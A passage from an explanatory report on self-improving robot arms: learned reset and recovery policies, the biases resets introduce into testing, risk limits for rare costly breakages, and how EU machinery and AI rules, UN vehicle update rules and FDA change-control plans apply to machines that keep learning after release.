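Human help also has to arrive in time. At the middle level of autonomy in *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a person need not watch continuously but must intervene on request within a time budget. That works for a pouch on the floor, but a jar that slips from one metre up lands in less than half a second, so the packing arm has to prevent that fall by itself.

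### Recovery on real robots

In *RoboClaw*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested learned resets on a real two-armed robot tidying a dressing table. For each task they trained a forward policy and a reset policy, and a vision-language model decided when to run each. For instance, after the robot placed a tube of primer in a drawer, it took the tube out and repeated the task. Each round of practice added 50 recorded attempts to the training data. Every figure in the results table comes from 50 trials.

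| Task | Reset policy | Forward policy, round 1 | Forward policy, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a bottle of body lotion | 72% | 42% | 86% |
| Put primer in a drawer and close it | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Insert a lipstick in a narrow slot | 86% | 4% | 46% |
| Wipe up a spill with a tissue | 78% | 22% | 52% |

The gains are too large to be luck, although people also contributed demonstrations and corrections after failed attempts. Collecting the same amount of data entirely by hand took 2.16 times as much human time, so the robot's resets saved 53.7% of that time.

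The reset policies failed in 22% of trials on average, even though Li and colleagues had designed the reset tasks to be easier than the forward ones. An unattended robot therefore needs to be able to detect a failed reset and respond to it. *RoboClaw*'s controller checks the scene, retries or chooses another skill, and calls a person if that doesn't work.

Whether a retry is enough depends on what the failure did to the scene. Li and colleagues call a failure non-degrading if it leaves the scene largely unchanged, as when the gripper closes on air beside an upright bottle, and the robot can try again at once. A degrading failure, such as knocking the bottle over, leaves a scene that the forward policy can't handle. In early rounds, people often had to stand the bottle back up. Li and colleagues later added recovery policies so the robot could do more of this itself, but they don't report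 success rates for those policies.

Recovery matters most in long jobs. If each of the four forward policies ran once at its round-5 success rate, all four would succeed 16% of the time. Li and colleagues report that the complete system, which can retry and recover, improved success on the whole job by 25% over their comparison methods, averaged over 20 trials.

Other systems plan the reset instead of learning one for each task. Dong and colleagues describe HALTER, which records how objects are arranged before a trial and combines reusable skills to restore that arrangement. It checks the scene after every skill and calls a person if a check fails. It can also reset new tasks for which a policy trained on a single reset rarely works. In *RADAR* (2026), a vision-language model plans each task together with its reverse. If the reverse fails, the system leaves the scene as it is and plans another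 task from there.

That avoids waiting for a person, but only while the scene still allows some useful task. FIND and a similar system, Tether, also choose the next task to fit the scene, but Dong and colleagues note that people still have to recover objects that the robot drops or overturns.

#### Retreating before the damage

*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to move the robot away before it does harm. It runs alongside an unchanged policy and predicts how likely a collision or a dropped object is and how soon it would happen. About once a second, a small controller decides whether to continue, save the arm's current position as a safe point, or return to an earlier safe point along a path checked for collisions. Lou and colleagues call this return a rollback, but it moves the arm and does not change the software version.

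After the retreat, the same policy tries again. This can work because many policies choose their motions partly at random, so the next attempt may take a different path. In 384 simulated runs with one policy, the share of runs with a dropped, toppled or disturbed object fell from 30.2% to 6.8%, and the share with a collision or other arm hazard fell from 20.8% to 5.2%. Task success stayed at about 59%. When the policy chose a new motion without retreating first, 13.5% of runs had a dropped, toppled or disturbed object.

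On two real robot arms, hazards fell by about 78% on average across three tasks (folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer), while task success stayed about the same. Each task had only 25 runs, so the exact reduction is uncertain.

Lou and colleagues state that a retreat restores the arm's position but can't undo changes to objects. A policy with a consistent error may also repeat it after each retreat. The method suits frequent, minor hazards, but a remaining hazard rate of several percent would be far too high if each hazard could injure someone.

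### What a reset leaves unchanged

A scene can look the same after a reset but behave differently. Suppose a cardboard box survives 20 firm grips and collapses on the 21st. If the packing arm grips the box 20 times with the incumbent version and then once with the candidate, the collapse counts against the candidate even though the incumbent weakened the box. Operators can reduce this bias by alternating the versions, replacing test items on a schedule, and recording how many times each item has been gripped, the motor temperature, and the pad thickness.

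The choice of starting conditions can also hide failures. Suppose the arm succeeds on 95% of picks from a tidy bin and 60% from a messy one, and a fifth of its real work starts with a messy bin. Its overall success rate in real work is then 88%. If every reset restores a tidy bin, tests will show 95%, and the arm will get no practice with messy bins, where it is weakest. People cause the same problem when they stand up every overturned bottle between trials.

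One remedy is to vary how far the reset goes. MEDAL, which Xie and colleagues compared with PAINT, trains its reset policy to return to any point along a human demonstration, so the robot practices from a mix of easy and hard starting points. Operators can also save scenes from real failures, rebuild them with sturdy items, and reserve a fixed share of practice for them.

### When one accident outweighs the savings

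Suppose the warehouse also ships antiques. A faster candidate saves 2 cents a pick, but once in 10,000 picks it shatters an antique worth 2,000 dollars. The damage averages 20 cents a pick, ten times the saving, and compensating the owner would not replace the antique.

A trial is a poor way to discover this.

| Picks by the candidate | Savings (dollars) | Expected damage (dollars) | Chance of no breakage |
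|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 200 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 600 | 6,000 | 5% |

Suppose a candidate version of the software saves 2 cents per pick but breaks a 2,000-dollar antique once every 10,000 picks on average. A trial of 1,000 picks would most likely save 20 dollars and break nothing, so the operators would release the candidate. If they rolled back to the old software at the first breakage, the candidate would on average have saved only 200 dollars by then, and the rollback would not restore the antique.

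A longer trial doesn't solve the problem. By the rule for zero accidents, the operators need about 30,000 picks without a breakage to show that the breakage rate is below one in 10,000, and the candidate still loses money at that rate. It breaks even at one in 100,000, and showing that the rate is below that would take 300,000 picks without a breakage, or nearly eight days of continuous work by all 16 arms. Testing a candidate this dangerous for that long would almost certainly destroy several antiques.

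The operators can set a limit before the trial instead. Suppose antiques make up 1% of picks, and the incumbent has packed them for years without a breakage. The operators send every item with a recorded value above 500 dollars to an arm that still runs the incumbent, which gives up only 1% of the candidate's savings. The remaining danger is an antique whose recorded value is too low. The candidate still saves money overall as long as the rule catches more than about 90% of antiques.

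Staff can check that without breaking anything. If they look up 300 antiques and find every price correct, the rule probably misses no more than 1%, which keeps the expected damage below 0.2 cents a pick. The limit also works even if no one understands why the candidate breaks things.

A person can approve each dangerous act that doesn't fit a simple rule. At 30 seconds each, approving picks of 16 antiques an hour would take eight minutes of staff time per hour. Approval helps only if the reviewer can see the hazard, and a reviewer who approves hundreds of harmless picks may stop looking carefully.

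This calculation works for goods with a price, but it is the wrong way to decide whether to risk injuring a worker. Limits on speed and force near people should therefore apply however much a candidate saves.

#### The cost of strict limits

Strict limits can also prevent useful learning. For example, a packing arm that may never touch anything fragile won't learn to handle fragile things. In a small grid world, Eysenbach and colleagues compared three ways of combining several networks' estimates of whether an action was safe. When an action needed a high estimate to be allowed, agents that relied on the average or the lowest estimate failed to solve the task. Only the most optimistic rule, which blocked an action only when every network rated it unsafe, let the agent explore efficiently. Lou and colleagues found that stopping at every predicted hazard reduced task success to nearly zero.

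The objection is strongest where mistakes are easy to fix. If the arm can pick a pouch up again, or a technician can replace a worn pad for a few dollars, a strict veto does more harm than good. Learned vetoes also become less strict with practice, because the robot can explore further as its reset policy improves.

When mistakes would cause permanent harm, operators can often have the agent practise on cheaper objects first. The arm could practise on ordinary pottery at five dollars a piece, where 100 breakages would cost 500 dollars, a quarter of the price of one antique. Pottery may not break in quite the same way as an old glaze, so the arm's first picks of antiques should still need approval. Engineers can measure the force and speed of each of those picks and relax the limit if both stay well below the level that would cause damage, without waiting to learn that level from a breakage.

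## What laws and technical standards require of machines that change after release

An engineer who relaxes a force limit or lets an agent retrain itself overnight may be changing a machine that has already passed a legal safety assessment. The packing arm's operators need to know when an update requires a new assessment, what they must test and record, and whether they must be able to restore an earlier version. European rules let a manufacturer plan some changes in advance. Rules for cars and medical devices deal with updates in more detail. Of the rules below, only the one for cars explicitly mentions restoring old software, as one of two options when an installation fails.

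### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, a 2006 directive governs new machines. The Regulation covers industrial robots but excludes road vehicles, which have their own rules, and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories.

A machine already in service needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as one only if it meets three conditions:

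1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Anyone who makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine or part, so a warehouse operator could legally become a manufacturer by modifying its own robot arms.

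The third condition makes the definition narrow. For example, an unplanned update might make the packing arm swing heavy items faster, which raises the risk to a nearby worker. If the existing sensors still stop the arm in time, nobody has to add a protective device, so the update is not a substantial modification.

Other parts of the Regulation still restrict that update. They set requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". The Regulation's list of definitions omits this phrase, but it plainly fits an arm that retrains every night. The control system must keep such a machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe. For all machines, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then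 change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazard, and the Regulation explicitly includes changes made while the machine is learning.

The duty to keep the machine correctable comes closest to a rollback requirement, but an operator could apparently meet it by repairing or restricting the machine instead. Designers must also pay particular attention to preventing a machine from dropping or ejecting a piece it is holding. This affects how operators switch versions, because a sudden change of control policy could shake a jar loose.

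Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess the foreseeable hazards of its intended evolution, but the Regulation does not set a number of trials or a success rate for later versions. The machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. Logs of safety-software versions must be kept for five years after each upload, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must be kept for one year. These retention periods apply to safety software, so they may not cover a grasping policy that crushes a customer's flour. Operators who want to trace such damage to a training run still need their own version records.

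The Regulation requires an independent body to take part in the assessment when a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm. A policy that only chooses grips does not fall into this category. The European Commission can change the list of machines that need this stricter assessment, and must consider, among other factors, how reversible an injury would be.

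### The AI Act and its postponement

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), covers AI in many sectors. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes the Act as risk-based, with the stricter requirements applying only to high-risk systems.

Like the Machinery Regulation, the Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but it defines the term differently. A change is substantial under the Act if the provider (the company that supplies the system) did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A change can meet this definition without requiring a new guard.

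The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Under its recital 128, reproduced by DATUREX, automatic changes in how such a system works are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the outset. The provider's technical documentation must describe these changes in detail, along with the measures that keep the system compliant. Under the same recital, a change such as a new operating system or software architecture can require a new assessment.

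The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The packing arm has such a loop if its success detector counts items balanced on the carton's rim as successes and the next policy trains on those picks. The Act doesn't prescribe a remedy, but one would be to have staff audit random picks.

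The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also removed machinery from most of the Act. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

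EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need two separate assessments, but that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. It also reported in August 2026 that no official European standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation were available yet. Manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act in the meantime.

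The parts of the AI Act that the Omnibus requires the Commission to carry over include the rules on feedback loops, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They do not include the article that makes an exception for changes fixed in advance. The Machinery Regulation's definition already excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned, but it does not require a detailed description of them. Even so, a manufacturer would have a weak case for treating every later version as planned just because the manual says the arm "will learn". The risk assessment must still cover the hazards of the intended evolution, and nobody can assess those without knowing what may change.

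If a high-risk system remains under the AI Act and its provider puts the model on the market before the new dates, the high-risk rules generally apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The Omnibus does not specify whether overnight retraining can be such a change.

### Vehicle updates and what counts as a way back

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156*, which took effect in January 2021, governs software updates for road vehicles in the countries that apply it. Manufacturers first need a certificate for their process for preparing and delivering updates. They then check whether each update affects the vehicle's approval, for example because earlier test results no longer cover the modified vehicle.

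India has a similar rule, AIS-190. ICAT's *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024) explains that a manufacturer may install an update that only fixes bugs without contacting the authority, as long as the process is safe and secure and the manufacturer documents the changes. If the update may affect an approved system's compliance, the manufacturer must ask the test agency for an extension or a new certification.

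The UN rule (2021) requires manufacturers to record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, any approval sought, and confirmation that it passed its tests. They must also be able to identify every software version, the relevant hardware, and the other systems that depend on the updated one. An engineer needs much the same information to restore a packing arm.

If an update fails or stops partway, the vehicle must restore the previous version or enter a safe state, which the rule defines as an operating mode "without an unreasonable level of risk". An update may start only if the vehicle has enough power to complete it and any recovery.

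A safe state may leave the machine unusable. Volvo's *No Start Condition After Over The Air Programing* (2026), a service bulletin for trucks in the United States, describes a truck that blocks its starter when a wireless update of one control unit begins. If the update fails critically, the engine can't start until someone unblocks the starter with a diagnostic tool. On a packing arm, an interrupted installation might combine new weights with old conversion ranges. The arm would be safe if it stayed still with an empty hand, but it couldn't pack anything until an engineer arrived.

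The duty to restore or enter a safe state applies only to updates that do not install properly. It does not cover the software behind the Tesla and Waymo recalls, which installed correctly and then drove badly.

Regulators are still revising the UN rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) records that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations has adopted a first series of amendments, and describes the proposal as an update to the provisions on software identification numbers. A separate standard, ISO 24089, covers how companies should organise software update work, including assembling and deploying update packages, according to iTeh's *Road vehicles — Software update engineering*.

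### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed the idea of planned changes furthest, for medical devices. In December 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, and in December 2024 the FDA published final guidance on these plans for devices with AI. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each. Other changes follow the normal rules and may need a new submission.

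The plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the system, test the result against fixed criteria and deliver the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol controls those risks. If a new version fails the criteria, the manufacturer should not release it.

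The same structure would suit packing arms, although they are not medical devices. The first part of an arm's plan could allow nightly changes to the policy weights for listed items of up to 2 kg, while keeping the network design and the limits on speed, force and workspace fixed. The protocol could require each candidate to pass a comparison with the originally assessed version on concealed test items before it is released to one arm and then to four. The risk assessment might identify harder grips as a danger to fragile goods and require staff to open 300 packed cartons before a wider release.

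The table applies this imaginary plan to changes that an improvement loop might propose.

| Overnight change | Within the plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New weights for the same network | Yes, if they pass the tests | The plan fixes the training method and the limits |
| A note to grip blue pouches lower | Only if the plan also covers memory | A note can change behaviour as much as new weights can |
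| Return to an earlier version | Yes, if the plan lists it and it suits the current hardware | Operators can't wait for an assessor at 2 a.m. |
| Packing kitchen knives for the first time | No | A dropped knife is a new hazard that the tests did not cover |
| Raising the top speed from 1 to 1.5 m/s | No | With a separate monitor, the stopping distance grows from 13 to 27 cm |
| Retraining the detector that stops the arm for people | No | It is a safety function that learns |
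| Editing the training code, the gate or the test items | No | The evidence for every later version depends on them |

Before the arm uses a change outside the plan, someone has to assess whether it is a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation. The higher speed could be one if the longer stopping distance requires an additional protective device and changes to the safety controls.

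#### A test that runs every night

An assessor who approves a plan is relying on a test that operators may use hundreds of times, so small error rates add up. Suppose 20 of a year's candidates are five points worse than the assessed version. The test described earlier, with 565 picks per version, would wrongly pass each of them about 2.5% of the time. The chance that at least one reaches service during the year is

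$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 40\%$$

To reduce that chance to 5%, the test would have to pass each bad candidate no more than about 0.26% of the time. Such a test would need about 950 picks per version, or nearly five hours of work by four arms.

The plan should also require fresh test items from time to time, and keep the originally assessed version as the reference so that small permitted losses can't add up.

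### Whether a certificate can survive continued learning

One view is that a certificate applies only to the version tested. Retraining can change a network's behaviour in any situation, including ones nobody thinks to retest, so old results are weak evidence about the retrained network. The UN vehicle rule partly reflects this view by requiring manufacturers to check whether earlier test results still apply.

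The opposing argument is mainly practical. In *ICAN-DEPLOY*, Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026) consider a fleet of a million autonomous vehicles, each updated about once a week. If every update gave the vehicle a new identity, certifiers, insurers and regulators would have to process a million changes a week, and revalidating a certificate typically takes hours to days. They conclude that frequent recertification is impractical for robots that retrain often.

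One solution keeps the robot's cryptographic identity constant when its existing skills are updated. The identity is a hash of six inputs: the agent's basic instructions, two sets of rules, its operator-assigned profile, the version of the underlying runtime software, and the names of its skills. Because the hash includes each skill's name but not its version, updating the skill "grasp" from 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 leaves the identity unchanged, while adding a new skill changes it.

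Qin and colleagues ran 100 canary releases on a simulated Franka arm. The hash stayed the same through all 400 recorded transitions. When they added the skill versions to the inputs, every release produced three different hashes. They also crashed the software during 50 releases. The system returned to the old version every time, whereas a variant without the recovery code left the new version active every time. This is useful evidence that the software can undo an interrupted release, but the tests were simulated and involved no physical damage to repair.

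The constant hash is much weaker evidence about safety, because it follows from the choice of inputs. A serial number painted on the arm would also have stayed the same through 100 updates. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their result may be true by definition, but reply that the hash does change when it includes the versions. This confirms that the inputs determine the result, but it doesn't show how the arm behaves.

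Suppose version 1.1.0 of the packing arm's grasping skill squeezes twice as hard and crushes 5% of items. Its hash stays the same because its name hasn't changed. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a later version may behave "arbitrarily differently" and that a more aggressive use of torque would not show in the identity. But they claim in their abstract that a system certified once can receive "arbitrary capability evolution" under the same certificate, as long as only versions change. That claim depends on the separate checks the system applies to each version and each use of a skill. An assessor would have to examine those checks, and the experiment did not test whether they catch a harmful grip. Each simulated release included only five grasp commands, far too few to detect a typical regression.

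A constant identity can also make it harder to clean up after a faulty version. Qin and colleagues count it as an advantage that all memory entries written during a release carry the same hash, because auditors have only one identity to search for. But to quarantine a faulty version's data, engineers must know which version wrote each entry, and with a constant hash they have to match the entries against a separate log of version changes. The simplest solution is to store both the constant hash and a version label, so that an insurer could find the arm's history and an engineer could find the policy that was running. The Machinery Regulation and the UN vehicle rule both require information about the installed software, so a constant hash alone would not satisfy either.

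A certificate can stay valid as a machine learns if it covers something that learning can't change. If separate hardware limits a robot arm to 1 m/s and the agent can't alter that hardware, a test of the limit remains valid for every policy the arm runs, provided the brakes and the load stay the same. A measured success rate, or a finding that the arm doesn't crush flour, applies only to the version tested, and operators have to establish it again for the next. A certificate for a learning machine could therefore cover the fixed limits permanently and require each version to pass a test of its learned behaviour.

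The test itself needs rechecking as products and equipment change. The UN vehicle rule offers a model, since the certificate for a manufacturer's update process lasts at most three years and the authority can verify compliance at any time. A fleet that retrains every night would produce more than a thousand candidate versions in three years, so its assessor might reasonably want to recheck the test sooner than that.
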